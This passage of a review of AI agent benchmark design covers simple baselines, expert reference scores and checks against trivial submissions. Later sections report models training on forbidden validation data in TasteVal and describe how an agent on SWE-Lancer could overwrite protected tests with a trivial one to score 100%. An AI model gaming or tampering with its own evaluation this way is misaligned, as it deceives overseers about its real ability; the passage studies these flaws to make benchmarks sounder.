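All three succeeded more often than the rule had in 2022, yet two of them had a lower average score. The rule always buys something, and its failures still earned an average reward of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for Gemini's. Many of Gemini's failures probably ended without a purchase, since the agents had only 15 steps. In trial runs for *Repairs for Whom?*, a Llama model ran out of steps in 80% of attempts under the same limit, and the researchers raised the limit to 25.

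### Simple baselines that call a model

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) asked whether elaborate agents were better than very simple ways of using the same model. Their main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem description includes a few example tests, and the finished program counts as correct if it passes a separate set of tests.

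They re-ran three published agents that use the example tests to improve a failed program. LDB debugs it. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. LATS, from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), explores many alternative attempts as branches of a tree. Against these the researchers set a plain model, which answers once, and three baselines of their own:

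- **Retry** asks the same model again, up to five times in all, until a program passes the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5.
- **Escalation** starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time a program fails, ending with GPT-4.

The table gives averages over five runs, with the cost of all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

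| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB, the most accurate of the published agents, was as accurate as warming but cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was five points less accurate. Both LATS and Reflexion had lower average accuracy than plain GPT-4, although the results of individual runs overlapped. The researchers found much the same pattern when they repeated the test with older versions of the models. They knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval.

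An agent that makes several attempts will usually beat a model that makes one. Without the retry baseline, a reader would probably credit the improvement to the debugging or the reflection, when the extra attempts alone might explain it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argued that evaluations must control for cost even when money is not a concern, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can raise accuracy.

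The evidence against elaborate scaffolds was narrower than the table may suggest. Plain GPT-4 failed only about 17 of the 164 problems, so no method had much room to improve on it. The weaker GPT-3.5 left more room, and LDB raised its accuracy from 73.9% to 80.2%. The paper gives no retry result for GPT-3.5, so the cause of that gain is unclear, but escalation scored higher still at less than half of LDB's cost. The simple baselines also need a way to tell when an attempt has failed. HumanEval provides example tests for this, but a WebShop agent learns its reward only after buying something.

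Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection help with programming, but thought these methods might help on harder problems. In the 2025 journal version, they changed a heading about a "lack of evidence" for such methods to one about a lack of clarity. They also added that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o combined with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the computing each used. This is evidence for reasoning that a model learns in training, but it doesn't show that the scaffolds of 2024 help.

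Other comparisons do show scaffolds making a difference. *A Training-free LLM Framework with Interaction between Contextually Related Subtasks* (2025) reports success rates for five GPT-3.5 scaffolds on WebShop, ranging from 29% for ReAct to 48% for its own method. But *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* found that 30 attempts with ReAct did about as well on WebShop as 30 with Reflexion, so the written reflections seemed to add little there. In the later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues found that general-purpose scaffolds were cheaper than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons but substantially less accurate. In one case, however, costs differed ninefold while accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

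### Two separate questions

Researchers call both WebShop's rule and warming "simple baselines", but WebShop's rule is a script, while warming uses a model to write every program it submits. Comparing an agent with a script helps to show whether the task needs a language model at all, and comparing it with a simple model-based baseline shows whether an elaborate scaffold adds anything to the model.

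The WebShop results from 2022 happen to contain a comparison of each kind, because PaLM shopped both with and without written reasoning:

| Step | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, no language model | 9.6% | |
| Act: PaLM chooses the actions | 30.1% | 20.5 points |
| ReAct: PaLM also writes out its reasoning | 40.0% | 9.9 points |
| Human experts | 59.6% | 19.6 points |

Replacing the rule with a model gained 20.5 points, about twice as much as adding reasoning to the model. Neither gain exactly measures what the model or the reasoning contributes. ReAct makes the model write more text for each purchase, and the paper doesn't compare it with an Act agent that uses the same amount of computing for extra attempts. The 20.5-point lead is over one particular rule, and a better script would have reduced it.

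Someone deciding what to buy needs to see an agent compared with both a fixed program and a plain model, because neither comparison can replace the other. HumanEval probably needs a model, since a fixed program that can't interpret an English description would solve few if any of the problems, but warming did as well there as the best elaborate agent. On some shopping site, an agent could beat both WebShop's rule and a plain model even though a somewhat better script would have done the job at almost no cost.

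Some agents are partly scripted. When Kapoor and colleagues examined STeP in 2024, it was the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. Its accuracy was 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent, and its developers had written policies for the benchmark's specific tasks. For example, it opened a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding "/user/" and the name to the site's address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. The design suited the developers' goal of building reusable routines for known tasks, but a reader of the leaderboard could easily mistake the result for a model's general skill with websites. Running the hand-written routines without the model, where possible, would show how much of the score they account for.

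### The objection that the rule was too weak

WebShop's rule is a weak baseline. It does exactly what the researchers told their human workers not to do, and any agent that reads the product page and selects the right colour will beat it. If a better script had scored 20% on WebShop (a hypothetical figure), the imitation agent's normalised score would have been 0.23 instead of 0.39, and ReAct's would have been 0.51 instead of 0.61.

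A better script would not have been hard to write. Without a language model, it could have checked the price, compared the words on each product page with the request, and selected any option whose name appeared in the request. The most that any such script could have scored with the rule's single search is the oracle's 52.6%, which is 43 points above the rule's 9.6%. It is unclear from the paper how much of that gap a day's programming would have closed.

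Holte made a similar complaint in 1993 about the usual baseline for learning programs. For agents, as for learning programs, the baseline should be the best simple procedure that the benchmark's authors can find. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark on running an online shop, the best model (0.700) scored higher than a rule-based checklist (0.638) but lower than a "smart-triage" operator (0.764).

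A script is a fair baseline only if its author wrote it without using the answers to the test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a table of the right answers could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks and would be very cheap to run.

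## 2024 to 2026: expert solutions as the upper reference

WebShop's experts were crowd workers buying everyday products. From 2024, researchers also built benchmarks from work that takes a specialist hours or months, such as machine-learning research and industrial planning. This work often has no single right answer, because a program can usually run a little faster and a plan can usually cost a little less. Outsiders therefore need an expert's result to judge whether a raw score is good.

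### RE-Bench: equal time for experts and agents

In *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gave experts and agents the same seven machine-learning research tasks and the same amount of time. Each task starts from working code. One task is to speed up a program that trains a language model further on new data, without changing what the program does. On each task, the working code it starts from scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

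Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution, which scores 1, in 24%. About three quarters of the attempts therefore scored below 1, so an agent that scored somewhat less than 1 could still have outperformed a typical expert.

The researchers compared experts and agents at three time budgets. An agent could split its time into several attempts, and only the best one counted.

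| Total time per task | Who scored higher | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents | 4 times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts | Narrow |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts | 2 times the best agent's score |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped most when time was short, but the experts gained more from extra hours. An expert may need two hours to understand unfamiliar code, but can use that understanding for the next six. An agent that makes many short attempts starts over each time, so more hours mainly give it more chances of a good result.

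The agents of 2024 are long out of date, but the comparison shows why an expert score should be reported with its time budget. A reader who saw only the two-hour result would have concluded that agents were far better than experts at this work, while the 32-hour result alone would have suggested the opposite.

### MLRC-Bench: the share of the gap closed

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of scale but takes its upper reference from competitions at machine-learning conferences. Its seven tasks include predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a model forget some of its training data. The organisers' baseline code scores 0 and the top human entry scores 100, so an agent's score is the percentage of the gap between them that it closes.

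An agent can try its changes on development data as often as its limits allow. The researchers then run its best version on hidden test data. When they couldn't use a competition's own test data, they made a new split and scored the winning entry on that split if they could reproduce the entry.

Each agent had eight attempts at a task, usually with a limit of five hours, and its best attempt counted. The table gives the percentage of the gap that each of three models closed using the same scaffold.

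| Task | gemini-exp-1206 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 43.1 | 47.5 | 14.6 |
| Backdoor triggers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 39.9 |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6 | −18.0 | −94.7 |
| Average of all 7 tasks | 9.3 | 5.4 | −5.2 |

Gemini's 9.3% was the highest average of any agent tested, but two thirds of it came from rainfall prediction. On two other tasks, Gemini did slightly worse than the baseline code. Zhang and colleagues think agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online. Claude's average is negative because of a single failure, on machine unlearning. Without that task, Claude would have averaged 9.7% and Gemini 9.9%.

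The quality of the baseline code also varied between tasks. In the backdoor task, which asks for the hidden phrases that make a tampered model misbehave, the baseline code did little better than guessing. Any sensible method could close part of the gap between that baseline and the expert solution, so Claude's 39.9% is less impressive than the same figure would be against good baseline code.

To test whether the agents mainly lacked ideas, the researchers gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top competition entries. Its average fell from 5.4% to 3.5%, which suggests it had trouble turning even good ideas into working code.

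The ceiling is the best entry in a competition, and entrants usually have weeks or months to prepare, so the 9.3% can't show how agents compared with an ordinary researcher. A competent person given the same five hours as the agents might also have closed only a small part of the gap.

### Difference and ratio scales

RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench use a difference scale, which measures how far the agent has moved from the floor towards the expert. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio scale instead, which takes the ratio between the agent's and the expert's results and needs no floor. Its 31 tasks come from operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things such as production, deliveries and stock. Clients had paid for the original projects, worth $3.68 million in total, and had accepted the experts' solutions before the researchers built the benchmark.

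The agent receives the client's files and a short brief, and it can put questions to a simulated client. A hidden program then checks whether the agent's plan obeys every rule in every test case. A plan that breaks a rule scores 0. For the others, the formula depends on whether the aim is a low or a high number:

quality when lower is better (such as cost) = expert's result / agent's result

quality when higher is better (such as profit) = agent's result / expert's result

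On both formulas the expert scores 1 and a better plan scores more than 1, as on the difference scale. The two scales can still rank agents differently, even on a single task. Take an invented delivery problem in which a simple script's plan costs 300 and the expert's costs 100. Two agents attempt it twice each:

| Agent | Cost, first run | Cost, second run | Average on the difference scale | Average on the ratio scale |
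|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B | 100 | 220 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Agent A scores higher on the difference scale, and agent B scores higher on the ratio scale. On the difference scale, every extra unit of cost lowers the score by 1/200. On the ratio scale, a rise in cost from 100 to 150 lowers the score by 0.33, while the larger rise from 150 to 220 lowers it by only 0.21, so agent B's bad run lowers its score less. A company paying for both plans would prefer agent A, whose plans cost 300 in total, while agent B's cost 320.

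When higher results are better and the expert's result is positive and above the floor, the difference and ratio scales rank agents the same way on a single task, because both scores rise linearly with the agent's result. The rankings can still differ when scores are averaged over several tasks. If a script makes a profit of 990 and an expert makes 1,000, an extra profit of 5 adds 0.5 to an agent's score on the difference scale but only 0.005 on the ratio scale. Improvements on tasks like this, where the script nearly matches the expert, therefore affect the average much more on the difference scale.

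A ratio also depends on which costs are included. Adding a fixed cost of 1,000 to every plan in the delivery example would raise agent A's ratio from 0.67 to 0.96, although its plans would be otherwise unchanged. Its score on the difference scale would stay at 0.75 because the fixed cost cancels out.

Dividing the agent's result by the expert's can mislead when results can be zero or negative. Some OR-License tasks ask for a trading strategy and grade it by its return. If the expert lost 5% and the agent lost 10%, the plain ratio would be 2, as if the agent had done twice as well. Wang and colleagues therefore convert both results to positive numbers before dividing, using a formula that never changes which result is better. For two of the trading tasks, they add 1 to the return, which gives the final value of each dollar invested. The agent in this example then scores 0.90/0.95, or about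 0.95.

The conversion also changes how much an improvement counts. If the expert gained 1% and the agent gained 2%, the plain ratio would again be 2, but the converted ratio would be 1.02/1.01, or about 1.01. Readers therefore need to know the conversion to interpret the score. The difference scale needs no conversion for negative results, as long as the expert does better than the floor.

The researchers tested eleven models with five runs per task. Here are five of them:

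| Model | Plans that obeyed every rule | Quality of those plans | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6% | 101.0% | 63.2% |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% |

The overall score is the product of the other two columns, and the expert scores 100%. Grok, the best model, scored 13.5 points lower, and 11.6 of those points were lost to plans that broke a rule.

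The quality figures are harder to interpret. Each model's figure covers only the plans that passed the check, so GLM's 101.0% may partly reflect which tasks it completed. The main results table also doesn't include a simple method for comparison. If a basic rule could produce a valid plan costing 5% more than the expert's, it would score about 95%, and the models' scores of 96.9% to 101.0% would range from slightly better than the rule to slightly better than the expert. If the rule scored 50%, all the models would be close to the expert by comparison.

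### Choosing the expert

A human score used as an upper reference depends on who took the test and under what conditions, and benchmark papers often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, 47 of them with a numeric score, and only one stated a time limit. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use.

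The benchmarks in this section show how widely the choices vary. TasteVal, the last in the table, is a 2026 benchmark of machine-learning research.

| Benchmark | Experts | Time per task | Result that sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 61 recruited specialists | 8 hours | A separate reference solution |
| MLRC-Bench | Competition entrants | Length of the competition | The top entry |
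| CO-Bench | The paper's authors | Up to 30 minutes | The authors' own solution |
| OR-License | Professional consultants | 4.7 months per project on average | The solution the client accepted |
| TasteVal | 24 recruited specialists | 67 hours of work (median) | The best of at least two attempts |

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) has the quickest and cheapest expert reference. It asked agents to write programs for 36 standard planning problems, such as packing containers and scheduling aircraft landings. The researchers, who had published widely in related areas, acted as the experts. They spent up to 30 minutes on each problem, about as long as the agents, and could use search engines, any software and any AI. The strongest agents used OpenAI's o3-mini. One of them, which repeatedly refined its best program so far, beat the experts on 25 of the 36 problems.

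Benchmark authors are easy to recruit and know the subject, but they may be unusually good at the problems because they know the benchmark better than an outside expert would. They also have an interest in the result. Recruited specialists don't have that conflict of interest, but they may have less experience with the exact problem.

Half an hour is also very little time for this work. The experts' programs gave valid answers on every test case for only 61% of the problems, compared with 56% for the agent that beat them on 25 problems. Given a day, the experts would probably have fixed many of these failures. The agent therefore did better than experts working under a tight time limit, and RE-Bench gives a reason to expect that more time would have favoured the experts.

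Individuals differ a lot, as WebShop's workers did, so having several people attempt each task makes the estimate more reliable. But specialists' time is expensive, and an average TasteVal attempt cost $9,123, including computing and pay at $119 an hour. Flat pay, as on WebShop, costs less but gives people little reason to keep improving an answer that is already acceptable.

An unfamiliar format can also lower an expert's score, as it probably did for the biologists in *ABC-Bench*. Several of their submissions contained programming errors, and the researchers recommend letting people use their normal tools even when the agents use different ones. The evaluation would then compare two ways of doing the job, and part of any difference could come from the tools.

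Whether experts may use AI depends on what the comparison is for. Experts working without AI show how a model compares with human skill, but an employer whose staff already use AI every day learns more from a comparison with experts who use it too. CO-Bench's upper reference comes from experts who could have asked a model for help, and its agents beat them. This kind of reference goes out of date quickly, because the same experts would probably score higher with a newer model.

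Finally, researchers have to decide whether to compare average or best results. If three experts score 40, 60 and 80, their average is 60 and their best result is 80. An agent that averages 70 beats the experts' average but not their best result. A fair comparison normally treats both sides alike. MLRC-Bench compares an agent's best of eight attempts with the best human entry. TasteVal compares a model's average with the best human attempt, which is a harder test for the model.

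### TasteVal: models that pass the expert

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited some of the most qualified experts of any benchmark discussed so far for *TasteVal*, and the best models still scored higher. The benchmark measures how well participants choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is one part of research skill. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and adapting a trained model to a new purpose. In an example that the researchers wrote but did not use, participants must pick 500 million tokens, or pieces of text, from a pool of five billion to train a small model in nine languages.

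To keep programming skill out of the comparison, the researchers divided the work:

1. A model or a human expert describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code and runs the experiment.
3. The coding agent reports the results without recommending what to do next.
4. The model or expert decides on the next experiment, until the run has used 40 hours on one GPU, the type of processor used to train AI models, or 120 hours have passed.

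The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience directly related to their tasks. The researchers paid them to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the ceiling. A deliberately weak solution that required no research skill served as the floor.

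Jaffe and Sherburn report two results for each model. The performance multiplier is the normalised score of the final solution. The compute multiplier shows how efficiently the model used its GPU time. Because two runs rarely end level, the researchers compare them at the lower of the two final scores:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed to reach that score / GPU hours the model needed

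If the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2, and its performance multiplier is 1.5. If another model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert reached 0.6 after 10 hours, that model's compute multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Six of the 20 models from the main comparison appear here, with 95% intervals in brackets:

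| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

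Opus 5.5 beat the experts on both measures, though the interval for its performance multiplier only just excludes 1. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also scored above the experts, but their intervals include 1, so their leads could be due to chance. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and results differ greatly from task to task.

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Models have been getting much faster at reaching good solutions, but the solutions themselves have improved more slowly.

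The comparison favoured the experts in two ways. It set each model's average over six runs per task against a ceiling defined by the best human attempt, which by the definition used for BioDesignBench is closer to an oracle than to a single expert. It also allowed more spending on each human attempt. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt, so the same money could have paid for many more model runs.

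The unfamiliar set-up may have handicapped the experts. A monitoring program rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or too detailed, including 5.6 per run from the experts but only 0.5 from Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten, so they were evidently learning the format. The researchers do not regard the rejections as clear evidence that the format put the experts at a disadvantage, because rejected experiments used no GPU time and none of the experts ran out of working hours.

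A high score can also come from breaking the rules. After each run, an auditing agent examined every submission, and the researchers manually reviewed the ones it flagged and discarded those that broke the rules. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which is forbidden in every task. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. A check like this makes a score above the expert's much stronger evidence of skill.

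In RE-Bench, the experts overtook the agents as time went on. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for the same pattern by scoring what each participant had achieved at earlier cutoffs. From 10 GPU hours onwards, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, and the models' ranking hardly changed. They found no clear sign that a longer budget would have put the experts ahead.

Several things probably account for the difference from RE-Bench. Newer models make better use of late hours. Fable 5.1 still improved its solution after 30 GPU hours in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. TasteVal's experts had also read about the subject in advance and left the programming to the coding agent, so they may have lost less time at the start. In addition, thinking time counted toward RE-Bench's eight hours, while TasteVal's 40 hours included only the time when the GPU was busy. However, cutting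 off a 40-hour run after 10 hours is not quite the same as giving someone 10 hours, since a person with less time would plan differently.

The tasks also suited models because everyone could see a reliable score after each experiment. For four tasks, the researchers made a harder version that hid the score and the method for calculating it. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts had attempted only the original version, where they could see the score, so the model's multiplier might have been higher if the score had been hidden from them too.

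To check whether the models had won through original ideas, the researchers had another model classify 540 final submissions. It found that 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing method and 8% changed a component. None had a component that was new to research, and neither did the experts' submissions. Beating the expert on TasteVal therefore means using known methods better within a fixed budget. The benchmark does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

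### Scores above 1

Once agents outscore the expert, researchers have to decide how much the excess should count. Suppose an agent scores 1.6 on half of a benchmark's tasks and 0.4 on the other half. Its average is 1.0, the same as the expert's. If the researchers cap every score at 1, its average falls to 0.7.

Capping scores at the expert's level is useful for readers who want to know whether the agent could replace the expert on every task. But a capped score, like the optimality gap for Atari games, does not count any lead over the expert, so it would hide much of the recent progress on TasteVal.

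In the headline result of *IDA-Bench*, the data-analysis benchmark, an agent passes a task if it matches or beats the human's score. The three best agents passed 40% of the 25 tasks. The pass rate is easy to understand, but an agent that narrowly misses the human's score gets the same result as one that submits nothing.

Uncapped scores keep this information but let better results on some tasks offset failures on others. In OR-License, Wang and colleagues leave quality uncapped. If an agent produces valid plans for a share r of the tasks, all with the same quality q, its overall score is r × q. An agent with valid plans for 80% of the tasks could therefore match the expert's overall score if those plans were 25% better than the expert's.

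To see how much this matters, they also calculate stricter averages, in which the agent's score in this example is q × rᵃ. With a = 2, the valid plans would have to be 56% better than the expert's to make up for the failures. The eleven models ranked in the same order at every value of a they tried between 1 and 3. Average quality was never more than about 1% above the expert's, so in practice high scores made up for very few failures.

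TasteVal combines task scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root. This also limits the effect of a single high score. If a model scores 8 on one of eight tasks and 1 on the others, its ordinary average is 1.88 and its geometric mean is 1.30. A single score of 0 would make the geometric mean 0, so TasteVal gives a model 0.01 on any task where it never beats the floor.

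Another option is to use the best known solution as the upper reference instead of an expert's, which leaves more room above a typical specialist. CO-Bench uses both references. Its main score compares each answer with the best known result for that test case. On this scale, experts working for half an hour averaged 0.80 and the best agent averaged 0.84, still well short of the best solutions in the literature. With only the expert reference, a reader might think there was little left to improve.

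A scoring formula has to allow for agents that beat the best known solution. Sun and colleagues report that agents did so on three problems, but their published formula divides the smaller of the two results by the larger, so it penalizes a new record. If the best known plan costs 100, an agent that finds one for 80 scores 0.8, the same as an agent whose plan costs 125. Dividing the expert's or record holder's cost by the agent's, as OR-License does, would give the 80 plan a score of 1.25.

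If the researchers update the upper reference whenever someone sets a record, scores from different years can't be compared unless someone recalculates the earlier ones. If they keep the old record, agents can again score above 1. A record can also be so far above ordinary performance that most agents score close to 0.

TasteVal keeps the expert at 1 and adds a reference above it, because the compute multiplier measures only how quickly a model reaches the expert's final score. If two models both passed the expert after 20 hours, they would get the same multiplier even if one finished at 3 and the other at 1.5. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results to the expert's scale using models that they can compare with both the expert and the other reference. If such models have compute multipliers of 0.8 against the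 expert and 0.4 against Opus 5.0, then Opus 5.0 counts as twice as efficient as the expert. A new model that is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 then gets a multiplier of 3.

This method keeps old scores unchanged and lets researchers add another reference when models surpass the current one. The conversion adds uncertainty because it assumes that one reference is ahead of another by the same factor at every score level. The factor also varied up to ninefold between tasks, so the researchers estimate it separately for each task. The method works only if the tasks leave room for better solutions, and the researchers chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above the experts' scores.

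## 2025 to 2026: trivial submissions as a test of the benchmark

WebShop's rule and TasteVal's experts gave readers a scale for judging an agent's score. From 2025, researchers also used simple procedures to test whether a benchmark works. If an empty answer, or any other submission that can't count as doing the task, scores well, the benchmark is faulty.

### Doing nothing on τ-bench

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that the empty response that passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks also passes 6% of its retail tasks. The agent in these tasks talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and can change its database. A refund request shows how an empty response can pass:

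1. A customer asks the agent to cancel a flight and refund the ticket.
2. The agent should look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse.
3. The grader compares the final database with the one that a correct agent would have left. On some tasks it also looks for certain words in the agent's replies, but on this one it doesn't.
4. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged. So does an empty response, and both pass.

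An agent that misread the booking and refused for the wrong reason would also pass. An agent fails only if it changes the database, for instance by paying the refund.

Tasks in which the agent should refuse a request belong in the benchmark, because an agent that grants every refund would cost an airline a lot of money. But an agent that does nothing gets the same grade on them as one that correctly refuses. One remedy would be to pair each request that the agent should refuse with a nearly identical one that it should grant, and to give credit only when the agent gets both right. A do-nothing submission would then score zero on every pair. A simpler remedy is to report the two kinds of task separately. A score of 35% on the airline tasks could come from an agent that handles most of the refusals and almost none of the bookings, or from one that handles about half of the bookings and few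 of the refusals.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026), Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran τ-bench's grader on empty conversations and found that 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%) passed. If Zhu and colleagues used the same 115 tasks, their 6% is about seven tasks, or two more. Neither paper explains the difference, but the teams may have used different versions of the task list. The difference matters little in practice, since an agent that does nothing scores 4% to 6% on the retail tasks by either count, far less than the 38% it scores on the airline tasks.

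The weakness lies in the tasks, since the part of the grader that compares databases worked correctly. When Zhang and colleagues took a conversation that had passed and changed one database entry to a wrong value, the score fell from 1 to 0. A wrong answer to the customer had the same effect.

### The rule that doing nothing must lose

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (October 2026) made this test a general requirement in *Beyond Leaderboards*. They work at the software company EPAM, where they compare language models for particular jobs, such as moving programs from one database system to another. Their method requires a summary score to beat that of a "degenerate agent", a check they also word as "the null agent must lose". They run it before letting any automatic process adjust prompts to raise a score, because that process might otherwise reward the wrong behaviour.

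Applying the rule takes a reference agent to compare with and a margin, because a lead of one or two tasks could be chance. A headline score is then admissible only if

reference agent's score − do-nothing score > margin

The margin should be larger than the variation between repeated measurements. One of EPAM's model-based graders gave a different verdict on 16.2% of the items when it graded them again. With the GPT-4o agent as the reference, the airline score fails for any margin, because 35 − 38 is negative. The retail score would pass easily. In a small test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o passed between 40% and 67% of 15 retail tasks, depending on the scaffold.

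In database migration, an empty file could come first if an evaluator ranked converted programs by how few errors the new database reports when it loads them. A conversion with one faulty line would rank below it. Even for real conversions, loading without errors is weak evidence of correctness. Of 114 converted units that EPAM's migration agent had accepted, 25 were wrong or impossible to verify. Grynets and colleagues therefore treat a comparison with the original database's behaviour as the strongest evidence. An empty file would fail that comparison wherever the original program returns a result.

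### Submissions that only look like work

A grader can reject an empty answer and still accept a worthless one. Zhang and colleagues found this in ComtradeBench, their own earlier benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent submits the records, a short description of them and a log of its work. The researchers gave the grader three prepared submissions, each with a tidy description and log:

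| Submission | Correct records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | None | 0.648 |
| 2,345 invented records | None | 0.987 |
| The true records | All | 0.987 |

The grader never compared the records with the true ones. To judge correctness, for example, it checked whether the number of records matched the number in the agent's own description. The score fell by 0.398 when the researchers paired the true records with a description that contradicted them, but it did not fall when they replaced the true records with invented ones. The true records beat the empty file by 0.339, so ComtradeBench would pass the do-nothing rule with any margin up to about 0.3, and only the test with invented records showed the full extent of the problem.

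This fault may be fairly rare. Zhang and colleagues examined the graders of nine benchmarks, four by running prepared submissions and five by reading the code. On two, ComtradeBench and ToolBench, an invented but well-formed answer could score as high as a correct one. Most of the others compare the result with a known answer or run tests on it. The grader of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, rejected all five invented answers it was given.

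Tests can also be weak. Zhu and colleagues point to tasks in KernelBench, which tests the ability to write fast programs for graphics processors. One task is to compute max(0, x − 2). If the random test inputs never exceed 2, the right output is always 0, so a program that always returns 0 will pass.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of them. The tests were in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach, but it could replace files there without the password, for example with a test that only checks whether 1 equals 1. An empty submission would not have revealed this flaw, so it matters which trivial submissions evaluators run.

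### Using a reference solution to prove a task solvable

Trivial submissions reveal tasks that are too easy to pass, but not tasks that are impossible, because a trivial submission should fail whether or not the task can be solved. To show that a task can be solved, developers need a reference solution that passes the same grader as the agents' work.

A working task can also break later. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, no longer worked because websites had changed. This understated one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. OSWorld had no automatic reference solution. Running one regularly would probably have revealed the broken tasks, whereas an agent's failures on them looked like ordinary mistakes.

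Six of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had something that could serve as a reference solution. τ-bench was one of them, so a reference solution alone did not protect it. The two checks are most useful together:

| Reference solution | Trivial submission | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The task separates real work from this shortcut |
| Passes | Passes | The correct outcome needs no work, or the grader is too lenient |
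| Fails | Fails | The task, the grader or the reference solution is broken |
| Fails | Passes | The grader rewards the wrong outcome |

The airline refund is in the second row. A benchmark developer wants every task to be in the first.

### FDE-Bench: how a task works

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, September 2026) applied both checks to a whole benchmark. The name refers to forward-deployed engineers, who set up software for customers. In each of the 136 tasks, the application's code already exists and the agent has to provide the configuration that turns it into a running service. The agent writes a new configuration in 66 tasks and repairs a broken one in 70. Some tasks need a single container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Others need several containers working together, often under Kubernetes, a system that starts containers and keeps them running.

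The agent receives a customer's request, a specification and the files. In one task, a stock-keeping service has to accept new parts, keep them when its database container is replaced, reject a wrong password, and report that it is ready only while the parts catalogue is reachable. The agent chooses how to do this. It can usually make up to 40 tool calls, and its time limit is always between 20 and 35 minutes.

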